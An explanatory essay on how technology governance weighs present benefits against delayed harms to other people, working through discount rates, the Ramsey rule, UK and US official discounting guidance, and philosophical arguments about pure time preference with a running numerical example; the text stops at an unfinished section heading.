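# Present Benefits, Delayed Harms and the Distribution of Risk in Technology Governance

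## What it means for harms to come later and fall on others

Technology governance means deciding which technologies people may build and use, and on what terms. Legislatures, regulators, courts and companies all take part. In many of their hardest cases, a technology benefits its developers and users immediately but causes harm later, often to people who gained little from it. Burning coal and oil provides cheap energy today but changes the climate for centuries. Social media platforms earn money as soon as people use them, while any damage to users may take years to appear.

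For more than a century, economists have worried about harms that come later and fall on others. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) argued that these harms arise because people discount the future irrationally and prefer themselves to their descendants. He called government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" and wanted it to protect exhaustible natural resources, by law if necessary. In *Pigou and Future Generations*, Collard (1996) interprets him as believing that future people should count equally with present people and that a generation left to itself would invest too little. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) gave a reason for concern that applies to modern technology in particular: the human power to act had outgrown the power to foresee the consequences.

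### Two gaps

Benefits and harms can be separated by a gap in time, when the benefits arrive first, and by a gap between people, when those who benefit are not those who suffer. Either gap can exist without the other. A smoker enjoys a cigarette now and may fall ill thirty years later, but the harm falls on him (leaving aside anyone who breathes his smoke). A noisy factory keeps its neighbours awake while it earns money for an owner who lives elsewhere.

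One way to look for the gap between people is to ask what role each person plays. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can hold several of these roles, and the method is used to look for combinations that are ethically troubling. The smoker holds all three roles, whereas the factory owner decides and benefits while the neighbours are only exposed.

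Analysts have often treated delay and harm to others as one problem. Revesz, in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives*, objects to this for pollutants that kill long after exposure. Some harm the person exposed after a latency period, while others harm later generations. To judge a latent illness, an analyst has to compare one person's wellbeing at two dates, but to judge harm to a later generation, the analyst has to compare the wellbeing of different people. A person's attitude to their own old age provides no standard for that second comparison. Revesz concludes that analysts have to decide separately for each of the two cases whether discounting is appropriate.

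### The running example

Suppose a technology earns £10m a year for 20 years for its 1,000 developers and first users. In year 60, it causes £600m of harm to a million other people. All sums are in today's prices, and the harm figure is the monetary value of everything those million people lose, including their health.

| | Those who gain | Those who bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
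| Total | £200m | £600m |
| Per person | £200,000 (£10,000 a year) | £600 |
| When | Years 1 to 20 | Year 60 |

Should a regulator allow it? The total harm is three times the total benefit if we ignore when each occurs, but each person who benefits gains more than 300 times what each person harmed loses.

Changing one feature of the example at a time separates the gaps. Suppose the £600m loss fell in year 60 on the same 1,000 people who had the benefit. Each would lose £600,000 after gaining £200,000, and the question would be one of prudence, whether they had thought hard enough about their old age. Suppose instead that the million people suffered their loss in year 1. They would be alive and able to complain, and the question would be whether the thousand may enrich themselves at other people's expense. The original example raises both questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

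### Basic terms

To compare sums that fall in different years, economists convert them all to a single date. They reduce a future cost or benefit by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, to find what it is worth today, called its present value. In an example from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, $100 due in a year has a present value of $95.24 at a discount rate of 5%. Each further year of delay reduces the present value again. Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from the UK finance ministry, requires officials to remove inflation before discounting.

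HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising proposals, briefly justifies discounting on the grounds that people generally prefer to receive benefits sooner and incur costs later. That is a reasonable description of a person planning their own life, but it doesn't fit the running example well, because the people who would like their benefits sooner are not the people who will incur the costs later.

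An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than those who decide. HM Treasury defines it in market terms as an effect of a transaction on anyone other than the buyer and the seller, with pollution as the standard harmful example and education as a beneficial one. The smoker's own cancer is not an externality, however late it comes, because he chose to smoke. In the running example, the whole £600m loss is an externality. If the thousand count only their own gains and losses, they see a gain of £200m and no loss.

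In ordinary speech, risk means a chance of harm rather than a certain harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) lists several technical senses alongside the everyday one. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as lung cancer is a risk of smoking. It can also be the probability of such an event, as when the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is put at about 50%. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, a usage that entered the field with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

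Multiplying in this way can make very different situations look alike. The harm in the running example is certain, but a 10% chance of £6bn of harm would have the same expected value, £600m. In that case, there would be a 90% chance that nobody lost anything and a 10% chance that each of the million people lost £6,000. The total can also stay the same when the losses fall on fewer people. If 1,000 of the million lost £600,000 each and the rest lost nothing, the total would still be £600m, but everyone would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin instead of a small, certain loss.

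Under the compensation test, also called the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change that helps some people and hurts others passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. This is much weaker than requiring a Pareto improvement. Broome's *Efficiency and future generations* defines a Pareto improvement as a change that at least one person prefers and that leaves nobody preferring things as they were. If the sums are compared at face value, the running example fails the compensation test, since a gain of £200m cannot cover a loss of £600m. But the winners could invest part of their gains for decades, so whether the technology passes depends on the discount rate. Even if it did pass, the million people harmed might still receive nothing.

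### Why people not yet born cannot defend themselves

Adults who suffer a harm today can vote against the politicians who allowed it, sue those who caused it, or bargain with them. These options remain if the harm is delayed but falls on the same people, or if it falls on other people who are alive now. They fail when the harm both comes later and falls on others. In year 60 of the running example, anyone younger than 60 had not been born when the regulator made the decision.

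Elections do not protect people who will be harmed later, because representative government responds to interests that can exert pressure now. As Jonas put it, "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." Lawsuits also fail, because nobody has a claim yet when the technology is first developed. By the time a million people have claims, sixty years later, a developer who was 30 at the start would be 90, and the company may have closed decades earlier.

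In the running example, the two groups could strike a bargain if they were all alive at the same time. If we ignore interest, the thousand would give up the technology for a little over £200m, or slightly more than £200 from each of the million, who would otherwise lose £600 each. Everyone would gain from the deal, but nobody can make it because the million who would pay for it do not exist yet.

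*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) explains how the absence of one party affects cooperation. It begins with pollution among countries that exist at the same time. Every country would rather that all cut their pollution than that none did, but each would also rather not cut its own, whatever the others do. So all pollute, and all end up worse off than if they had all cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a known solution is for the countries to agree on penalties for cheating. They also deal with each other over trade and security, which gives a country that cheats something to lose.

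The problem changes when the parties are generations that never overlap instead of countries. Every generation except the first would prefer that all of them limit their pollution. The first gains nothing from the restraint of later generations, and if it pollutes, the next has no reason to keep to a plan that its predecessors have already abandoned. The same is then true of each generation that follows. Penalties and returned favours cannot solve this, because the generations never meet. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner calls goods that bring benefits now and harms later "front-loaded", and expects each generation to produce more of them than it ethically should. The model assumes that a generation cares only about what happens in its own time, which is not true of most parents. The argument therefore identifies a strong pressure but does not show how far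 people give in to it.

Real generations overlap, and Broome shows that this allows later people to pay earlier ones through a chain of lives. A young person, Q, gives goods today to an old person, P, and later receives goods from R, who is younger still. R has in effect paid P, though the two may never have been alive together, and a longer chain can extend the payment across many generations. Public debt is the practical way to do this. In the running example, a government could forbid the technology, borrow to compensate the thousand for their lost £200m, and leave the million to repay the loan. The million would come out ahead as long as the debt, with interest, was still below £600m in year 60.

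Broome argues by the same reasoning that present people could remove the waste that greenhouse gas emissions cause without consuming any less. They would invest less in ordinary infrastructure and more in things such as windmills and insulation. Their successors would inherit fewer buildings and machines but a cleaner atmosphere, and would prefer the exchange. Broome thinks this would be unfair, because it lets polluters off for the injustice they have done, but more attainable than a sacrifice that present people have refused for decades.

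This shows that people not yet born can pay, but they still cannot propose the deal, refuse it, or hold anyone to it. Broome's own example of a forester shows the difficulty. Someone choosing today between oaks and redwoods will think about the price the growing trees will fetch when she sells the forest, the buyer will think about the next buyer, and so on until somebody fells the timber centuries later. The planter can only guess at what those last customers will want, through a chain of other people's guesses. But she has a reason to guess well, because she owns something she can sell. Nobody owns the harm in year 60 of the running example, so nobody loses money today by guessing wrong about it. Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates his picture but does not think it solves the basic problem. He seems right, because the debt arrangement works only if living people choose to set it up,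 and the gap in time weakens their reason to do so.

### What the decision-maker has to settle

To rule on the running example, a regulator has to decide how much weight to give later harms relative to present benefits. If a pound of harm in year 60 counts the same as a pound of benefit now, the technology does three times as much harm as good. If it counts for much less, the technology can do more good than harm, even though the facts about it are the same.

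The regulator also has to decide whose gains and losses count, and how much. The million may be poorer than the thousand, and losing £600 may mean a missed rent payment for one person and very little for another. People can also dispute whether many small losses can add up to outweigh a few large gains, and whether the thousand may impose any loss on people who never agreed to it. HM Treasury asks officials to consider how costs and benefits fall on different groups and places, but it defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. If half of the million lived abroad, half of the harm would fall outside that definition.

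The running example states that £600m of harm will come in year 60, but no real regulator has such a figure at the start. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a chosen simplification.

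Some harms stay hidden even after they have happened. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it.

- Chemical A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim.
- Chemical B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. The increase shows up in the statistics, but among the 15 or so patients nobody can tell which five owe their illness to the chemical.
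- Chemical C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, and random variation hides the increase completely.

Hansson's rule of thumb is that population studies reliably detect an increase in a disease only when its rate rises by about a tenth or more. Chemicals A and C harm the same number of people, but A's victims could go to court now, while C's will never find out that they were harmed.

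Gardiner notes that when effects lag far behind their causes, people struggle to connect the two, which weakens their motive to act. By the time they see the harm, they have already committed themselves to much more of it.

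## How a discount rate shrinks a delayed harm

To apply the compensation test to the running example, a regulator has to convert £200m of benefits and £600m of harm into present values. At discount rate r, a sum X due in t years is worth X/(1+r)^t today. If the technology pays its £10m at the end of each year and the rate is 3%, the first payment is worth £9.7m today, the twentieth is worth £5.5m, and all twenty together are worth £149m. The harm shrinks much more because it comes later. Sixty years of compounding at 3% multiplies a sum by 5.89, so the present value of the harm is £600m divided by 5.89, or £102m. The technology passes the test because this is less than the £149m of benefits.

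At 2%, the benefits are worth £164m and the harm £183m, so the technology fails a cost-benefit test. Cutting the rate by one percentage point raises the value of the benefits by a tenth and the value of the harm by four-fifths. The technology passes the test only at rates above about 2.2%.

Changing the discount rate can change the apparent cost of something without changing the payments. The UK has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands. After the Treasury lowered its discount rate in September 2026, an MP asked how this affected the total cost. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the government answered that the payments were still £101m a year in today's money and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed.

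### The Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate a discount rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928. The formula adds pure time preference (δ), which gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later, to the wealth effect (ηg). The wealth effect gives an extra pound less weight if consumption per person grows at rate g, because later people will then be richer and a pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The size of that difference depends on η. An extra pound adds half as much to the wellbeing of someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

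After t years of growth, people consume (1+g)^t times as much as they do now, so an extra pound adds only 1/(1+g)^(ηt) times as much wellbeing. Pure time preference then multiplies the weight on that wellbeing by 1/(1+δ)^t. The discount rate r has to shrink a pound by as much as these two factors do together:

(1+r)^t = (1+δ)^t × (1+g)^(ηt)

Taking the t-th root of both sides gives 1+r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η. When the rates are only a few per cent, multiplying out the brackets leaves terms too small to matter, and the result is close to

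r = δ + ηg

For example, if δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 2.5%. By year 60 people would be 3.3 times as rich as today, so an extra pound would do them as much good as 30p does now. Pure time preference reduces the 30p to 23p, the same result as discounting £1 at 2.5% for 60 years.

The wealth effect depends on a forecast of average consumption. If consumption fell by 1% a year instead, the same δ and η would give a discount rate of −0.5%, and the £600m harm would have a present value of just over £800m. The million people harmed in year 60 could also be poorer than average, or even poorer than the thousand who benefit today, and the formula does not account for this unless the analyst adds a welfare weight.

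### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the UK government in 2006. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, set them at 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%. At Stern's rate, the running example has discounted benefits of £173m and discounted harm of £261m. At Nordhaus's rate, these fall to £125m and £32m.

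Stern and Nordhaus reached different numbers because they disagreed about what a discount rate is for. Stern treated δ as an ethical question and set it at 0.1% a year to reflect only the chance that humanity would die out. That rate implies about a one in ten chance of extinction over a century. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match the returns people actually earn on their savings.

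The wealth effect accounts for 2.7 points of the 3.6-point gap and δ for only 0.9, although people often describe the disagreement as one about δ. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ, his rate would still have been 4.1%, and the running example would still have passed easily, with £135m of benefits against £54m of harm. Stern's verdict is more sensitive to δ. With a δ of 1%, his rate would have been 2.3%, and the technology would have narrowly passed.

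The larger part of the disagreement was therefore about η and growth. A high η seems egalitarian because it gives extra weight to gains and losses among the poor, but it also reduces the weight on harm to later people if they are richer than we are.

### Reading the rate off market returns

Another approach bases the discount rate on the returns available on investments instead of using the formula. Economists call this the social opportunity cost approach, because those returns are what society gives up by spending the money on something else. According to HM Treasury, the UK used this approach until 2003, when the Green Book switched to a rate based on time preference.

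The best argument for discounting is that there is another way to help the people who will be harmed. If investments earn 5% a year, £32m invested today will grow to £600m by year 60. So if forbidding the technology would cost present people more than £32m, they could instead allow it, put £32m into a fund and compensate every victim in full. Someone who cares about the million exactly as much as about the thousand can accept this argument, because it only compares two ways of helping the million. If forbidding the technology costs £125m, the value of the lost benefits at 5%, and the fund costs £32m, then forbidding it wastes money that could have gone to the million.

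But the argument holds only if someone sets the money aside and every government for sixty years leaves it alone. Otherwise, the low present value means only that present people could have paid. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot trade, save or bank health as they can money. A payment in year 60 may not make up for an illness that someone would have paid a great deal to avoid.

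The result also depends on which return the regulator uses. An average return of 5% comes from risky investments such as shares, and a fund invested in them might fall well short of £600m. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury, looked at index-linked government bonds, which protect investors against inflation and carry very little risk of default. In June 2026 these bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% above inflation, depending on how long they had to run. At 2%, the fund would need £183m at the start, which is more than the benefits are worth. So market returns favour allowing the technology if the regulator uses the return on risky assets and ignores the risk, but not if it uses the return on these bonds.

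CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, sent evidence to the Treasury's review. Its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026) recommended keeping the time-preference approach. Freeman and Groom agreed, but they also used market returns to check the formula, reasoning that a large gap between the two may mean the growth forecast is wrong.

### Why the rate may fall with time

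Nobody knows how fast an economy will grow over the next century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use lower discount rates for more distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and will never change. The year-60 harm is worth £330m today at 1% and £32m at 5%. The regulator wants the expected present value, which is the average of these two figures, £181m. A single rate of about 2.0% would give the same answer. Discounting at 3%, the average of the two rates, would give only £102m.

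The equivalent rate falls the further away the harm is. In this example it is 2.8% for a harm in year 10 and 1.4% for one in year 200. Over a long enough period, discounting at 5% reduces a harm to almost nothing, so nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance that the low rate is right.

This works only if the uncertainty is about something that lasts, because good and bad years that quickly cancel out would leave the long-run rate almost unchanged. Freeman and Groom tested this on UK consumption from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to make the rate decline much, but that uncertainty about whether the country might enter a long period of slower growth did make it decline. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. In their model, the safe rate falls by 0.75 percentage points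 over 100 years and little after that. This decline is more gradual than the one in the Treasury's earlier schedule, which relied on historical American interest rates.

A falling schedule can lead officials to reverse their own plans. Suppose a regulator assessing a harm 60 years away applies 3% to the first 30 years and 2.5% after that. An official who reopens the case in year 30 with the same schedule will apply 3% to the remaining 30 years, making the harm look 14% smaller than it did in the original plan. The revision makes sense if the official has learned that growth was fast, but without new information, the plan changes only because time has passed.

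### Why risk matters

Two projects can pay the same amount on average and still differ in value, because a pound is worth more when people are poor. Suppose that in nine years out of ten incomes are normal, and in the tenth a disaster halves them. Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25, which makes a pound worth 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. Now compare three investments that each pay £100 a year on average:

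| Investment | Normal year | Disaster year | Value, in normal-year pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll bridge | £111 | £0 | £100 |
| Government bond | £100 | £100 | £114 |
| Vaccine stockpile | £0 | £1,000 | £240 |

The bond is worth more than £100 because it still pays when people need the money most. The possibility of disaster makes safe payments more valuable, which is a reason to discount them at a lower rate. The toll bridge earns nothing in a disaster, so an analyst should discount its average income at a higher rate than the bond's payment. The stockpile pays only in a disaster, so its rate should be lower than either.

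Some economists have held that governments can ignore the risk of individual projects. They usually cite the Arrow–Lind theorem, under which the risk to each person becomes negligible because a government spreads its money over so many projects and the costs over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes the theorem hard to support. Investing in many bridges limits the loss if one collapses, but not the loss from a deep recession, which reduces traffic on all of them.

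### The UK's new rates

The 2003 Green Book set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, to reach 3.5%. (A table in Hilary Greaves's 2017 survey, *Discounting for Public Policy*, prints 4.5%, but the Treasury's figure was 3.5%.) Freeman and Groom explain in an earlier paper that the extra 1% covered everything from the end of society to the failure of a single project. Because this allowance raised the discount rate, a greater risk of catastrophe reduced the weight given to every later harm, including harms that a policy might prevent.

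Freeman and Groom rebuilt the rate in June 2026. They kept δ at 0.5% and raised η to 1.25. They also cut growth to 1.5%, because the old 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999 and both recent experience and official forecasts were lower. Then they subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%

They treated this figure as approximate and settled on 2% for risk-free payments after comparing it with bond yields, a survey of experts and other interested parties, and the guidance of other countries. For ordinary projects they added 1%, because the benefits of these projects tend to rise and fall with the economy. The 1% was a compromise between the welfare approach, which supported about 0.5%, and market returns, which supported about 1.9%.

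The resulting 3% applies to the first 30 years, and lower rates apply only to later years. A harm in year 60 therefore shrinks at 3% a year for 30 years and at 2.5% a year for the next 30. For projects whose effects last beyond about 125 years, the reviewers want officials to analyse effects on welfare directly, since small errors in the rate compound into very large ones.

They recommend a separate schedule of discount rates for projects that protect society in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. They call these projects social insurance. Like the vaccine stockpile, such projects yield most when the economy is doing worst, so the reviewers subtract 0.5 percentage points from the safe rate instead of adding 1. The resulting rate starts at 1.5% and falls after year 30 and again after year 75. A department would need the Treasury's consent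 to use this schedule.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £600m in year 60 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury before autumn 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £88m |
| Review, ordinary projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £118m |
| Review, before adding for risk | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.25% | £212m |
| Review, disaster protection | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £285m |

On the ordinary schedule, averting the year-60 harm is worth £118m, which is less than the £149m of benefits that the thousand would give up, so the regulator should allow the technology. If averting the harm counts as disaster protection, it is worth £285m and the regulator should forbid the technology.

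The running example would probably not qualify, because a million people losing £600 each is not a collapse of society. A technology that might cause a pandemic has a much better claim. But the harm in the example is certain, which makes the ordinary schedule hard to justify. The reviewers add 1% to the rate for benefits that shrink in bad times, and a fixed loss of £600m does not shrink. Without the addition, the harm is worth £212m and the benefits £164m, so the technology fails. The reviewers allow such adjustments only where they are practical and the evidence is good, since few UK departments know how closely their projects follow the economy. That restriction is sensible for a project like a bypass, but for a large, delayed harm, using a single rate for convenience could determine whether the technology passes.

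Freeman and Groom also advise officials to stop testing how their results change with the discount rate. In their view, a present value should express the Treasury's single best judgement of social welfare, and officials can address fairness between generations by publishing the undiscounted figures alongside it. That would at least show ministers the £600m. But the reviewers' own ranges for the formula's inputs allow a safe rate from 0% to 3.1%, which would put the present value of the harm anywhere from £600m down to £95m. A minister who saw only one present value would not know that the verdict switches at 2.2%, well inside that range.

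The old guidance also had a special rate of 1.5% for health, on the argument that growing wealth does not make a year of healthy life less valuable. The reviewers would instead have officials convert health into money, raise its monetary value as people get richer, and then discount it like everything else. With the old 3.5% rate and a value rising by 2% a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer. An official who forgot to raise the value would badly understate the harm from a delayed illness, because growth of 2% a year more than triples the value in 60 years.

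On 4 September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, which Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported as part of a plan to increase investment. The government had in mind railways and hospitals, whose costs come long before their benefits, but the cut also counts against technologies whose harms come long after their benefits. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

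The £285m figure depends on the reviewers' advice, because neither the 3% rate nor the promise of regular reviews determines how officials should treat protection against disasters. For a harm like the one in year 60, that treatment matters far more than the headline cut. Moving from the old schedule to the review's ordinary one adds £30m to the value of averting the harm, and moving from the ordinary schedule to the disaster one adds another £167m.

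### The American rate

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. In the 2003 version, the office told them to report results at both 3% and 7%. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017), which advises the president, explained the 3% as the rate at which an average saver discounts future consumption. The budget office estimated it from the return on long-term government debt, which had averaged about 3% above inflation over the previous 30 years. The 7% was an estimate of what private capital earns before tax. At 7%, the harm in the running example is worth only £10m and the benefits £106m.

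By 2023 the return on government debt had been much lower for many years, and the Biden administration replaced both rates with one. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) describes a rate of 2% that would update automatically with a moving average of yields on ten-year government bonds. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 guidance and restore the 2003 guidance. An American regulator deciding on the running example would have rejected the technology under the 2023 guidance and would approve it today at either official rate.

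Critics of the 2% rate objected that regulation displaces private investment as well as reducing consumption. If that investment would have earned 7%, they argued, a rule that returns 2% makes society poorer. They also considered government bonds the wrong benchmark, because bonds are safe and the benefits of most regulations are risky. They added that central banks and unusually high global saving had held bond yields down, perhaps temporarily.

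The first objection is weaker than it looks because the 7% figure is an average for private capital, and part of it is a reward for bearing risk. The 7% rate applies only to the share of a rule's cost that falls on investment, and analysts can count that share at a higher cost without discounting every later benefit at 7%. The worry about temporarily low yields applies less in the UK, where inflation-protected bonds yielded about 2% in 2026, after central banks had stopped buying bonds on a large scale.

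The objection about risk is harder to dismiss. Freeman and Groom also arrived at a safe rate of 2%, but they thought it was too low for ordinary projects and added one percentage point. On that reasoning, 3% is defensible for a typical American regulation, but 7% is not. It also supports a rate below 2% for rules that protect people against disasters, and the 2003 circular has no such rate.

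## Whether later people's harms may count for less

The wealth effect is a reason to discount money but not lives. Even if the million people in the running example are three times as rich as people today, dying at 30 would be no less bad for one of them. Only pure time preference (δ) gives that death less weight because it comes later.

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, warns that people often confuse discounting an outcome because it brings less wellbeing with discounting wellbeing itself. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, calls discounting wellbeing "pure" and discounting money "impure", and says the pure rate, δ, usually ranges from 0 to 1.5% a year.

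Putting a price on the death does not settle whether later deaths may count for less. The price rises as people get richer, as in the Treasury review's method for health, which roughly cancels the discount for later people's greater wealth and leaves δ.

If the rate of pure time preference (δ) is 1%, a death 100 years from now counts for 0.37 of a death today, so an official applying that rate would prevent one death now rather than two in 100 years. At the UK's rate of 0.5%, the later death counts for 0.61, and the official would prevent the two later deaths instead.

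### The case for equal weight

Many philosophers and economists think the rate of pure time preference, δ, should be zero because morality is impartial. Henry Sidgwick held this view in the nineteenth century, and Derek Parfit defended it in the twentieth. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He was not always so strict, however, and Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* quotes another passage in which he looks ahead to the death of the universe and remarks that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

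The philosopher Simon Caney argues that when a person is born does not affect what they deserve or how pressing their needs are, so penalising them for it is as arbitrary as penalising them for their race or gender. Caney is not a utilitarian, and neither was John Rawls, who also rejected pure time preference. Their positions count against Nordhaus's dismissal of Stern's near-zero δ as a product of British utilitarianism.

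Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, finds a gap in Caney's reasoning. A man can care most about his wife without thinking everyone else has a lower moral status. So even if a later death is just as bad as an earlier one, living people may still have reasons to care more about those close to them.

Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* includes another argument against a positive δ, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Imagine that Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's would change, but an analyst with a positive δ may still prefer the earlier life. If the delay is 100 years and δ is 1%, Sarah's later life would need 2.7 times as much wellbeing to count equally. Hardly any real policy could move one person's life by a century, so the case tests the principle rather than its everyday use. The argument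 also applies only to using δ to measure how good an outcome is. Someone who thinks we are permitted to favour nearer people can agree that Sarah's later life is better.

Anyone who discounts the future also has to decide how to treat the past. If deaths count for more the further back they occurred, then at a δ of 1% one death in 1826 was as bad as seven today, which is absurd. The alternative is to give past and present equal weight and discount only the future, but then people can foresee that they will regret their own decisions.

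Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but cares 60% less about a pleasure for each day he must wait for it. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. He values the first option at 0.4 and the second at 0.32, so he takes the one doughnut. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he weighs them equally and wishes he had chosen two. He has learned nothing new, and he could have predicted the regret on Monday. An official who prevents one death now, when doing so leads to two deaths in a century, would be in the same position if he lived long enough.

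Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan and then trying to reverse it, because Ben changes his mind only when it is too late to act. Mogensen thinks the charge of inconsistency does not apply to societies, because a society in 2026 and the same society in 2126 consist of different people with different loyalties, and it is not irrational for different people to disagree. That seems a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it does not help the people who bear the two deaths.

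### Favouring our own descendants

Common morality allows parents to put their children before strangers. Similarly, the economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that each generation recognises a duty to treat all generations equally but does not feel bound to sacrifice itself completely to that duty.

Mogensen develops the idea under the name "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and the one after it of our grandchildren and their cousins. We may be strongly partial to our children and somewhat less partial to our grandchildren, and the partiality keeps fading as the relationship becomes more distant. Time matters only because people born later are usually more distant relatives.

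Parfit replied that kinship cannot support a constant rate, because only our extra concern for relatives fades, not the concern we owe to everybody. A remote descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this limit and notes that a δ of 1.5% over 500 years makes one person's wellbeing today count as much as that of 1,710 people then. To defend this by kinship, we would have to value one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

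Kinship also gives no reason to discount later harm when the people affected now and later are all strangers. Suppose a citizen of a rich country can either pay for clinics in a poor country today or prevent damage there a century from now. She is related to no one in either generation, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer the earlier one.

Mogensen answers that people can have reasons together that none of them has alone. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger, Zoya, are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Neither parent has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Mogensen suggests that everyone now alive, acting jointly on a problem such as climate change, may favour the next generation in the same way.

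This is probably the best ethical case for a positive δ, but it justifies less than economists usually want. The rate has to fall towards zero, and the argument fits decisions that humanity takes as a whole. In the running example, one country's regulator decides for the benefit of a thousand people, and the million may include none of their descendants. Caney, Parfit and others would also keep partiality out of the valuation. They accept that we may sometimes favour our own, but they treat this as a limit on our duty to produce the best outcome, so a later person's wellbeing remains as valuable as anyone's.

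### How much a zero rate would demand

Investments grow, so a pound we give up today can provide later people with several. If their wellbeing counts as much as ours, it seems we should keep saving until we are living on very little. Greaves reports Arrow's calculation that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income.

A number like that follows from a simple model in which capital always earns a return r and society saves a share s of its income. Wealth and consumption then both grow at g = s × r. With δ at zero, the Ramsey rule requires r = ηg, so r = η × s × r, which gives s = 1/η. If η is 1.5, society should save two thirds of its income.

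The sacrifice seems worse because its beneficiaries will probably be richer than the people who make it. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that providing for the poor of the twenty-first century would have been a heavy burden for wealthy Victorians, whereas today's billionaires could do it easily. They think it may be equally unfair to ask today's rich to relieve poverty in a future that will have far richer people.

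But raising δ is a weak remedy. In the simple model, with a return of 5%, raising δ from zero to 1% reduces the required saving from 67% of income to 53%. Doubling η to 3 while keeping δ at zero reduces it to 33%. According to Greaves, some economists conclude from Arrow's result that η should be higher, while others observe that faster technical progress would also reduce the required saving.

Tarsney (2017) objects in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to favour nearer people over more distant ones. An American with a modest sum for charity should prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, even though Belize is closer. A discount rate conflates how much someone must give with where the gift does the most good. If the discount rate δ never falls below some positive level, an official must prevent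 the loss of one limb in 100 years rather than a thousand deaths sufficiently far in the future.

Tarsney also doubts that discounting solves the problem of endless saving. He imagines a man sent to Hell by mistake, with a pass for one day in Heaven that doubles in value each day the man waits to use it. If the man maximises his wellbeing without discounting, he will wait for ever. Discounting by 51% a day would get him to leave, but not if Satan made the pass triple in value each day. Satan could also exploit the discount rate by offering one day in Heaven now, followed by eternity in Hell. Anyone who discounts by 51% a day would prefer that to an eternity of mild contentment.

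The argument from sacrifice also concerns what present people must give up to make later people better off. In the running example, present people only have to forgo £200m of gains that would cost later people £600m, and no one has to live frugally to do so.

### The chance that later people will not exist

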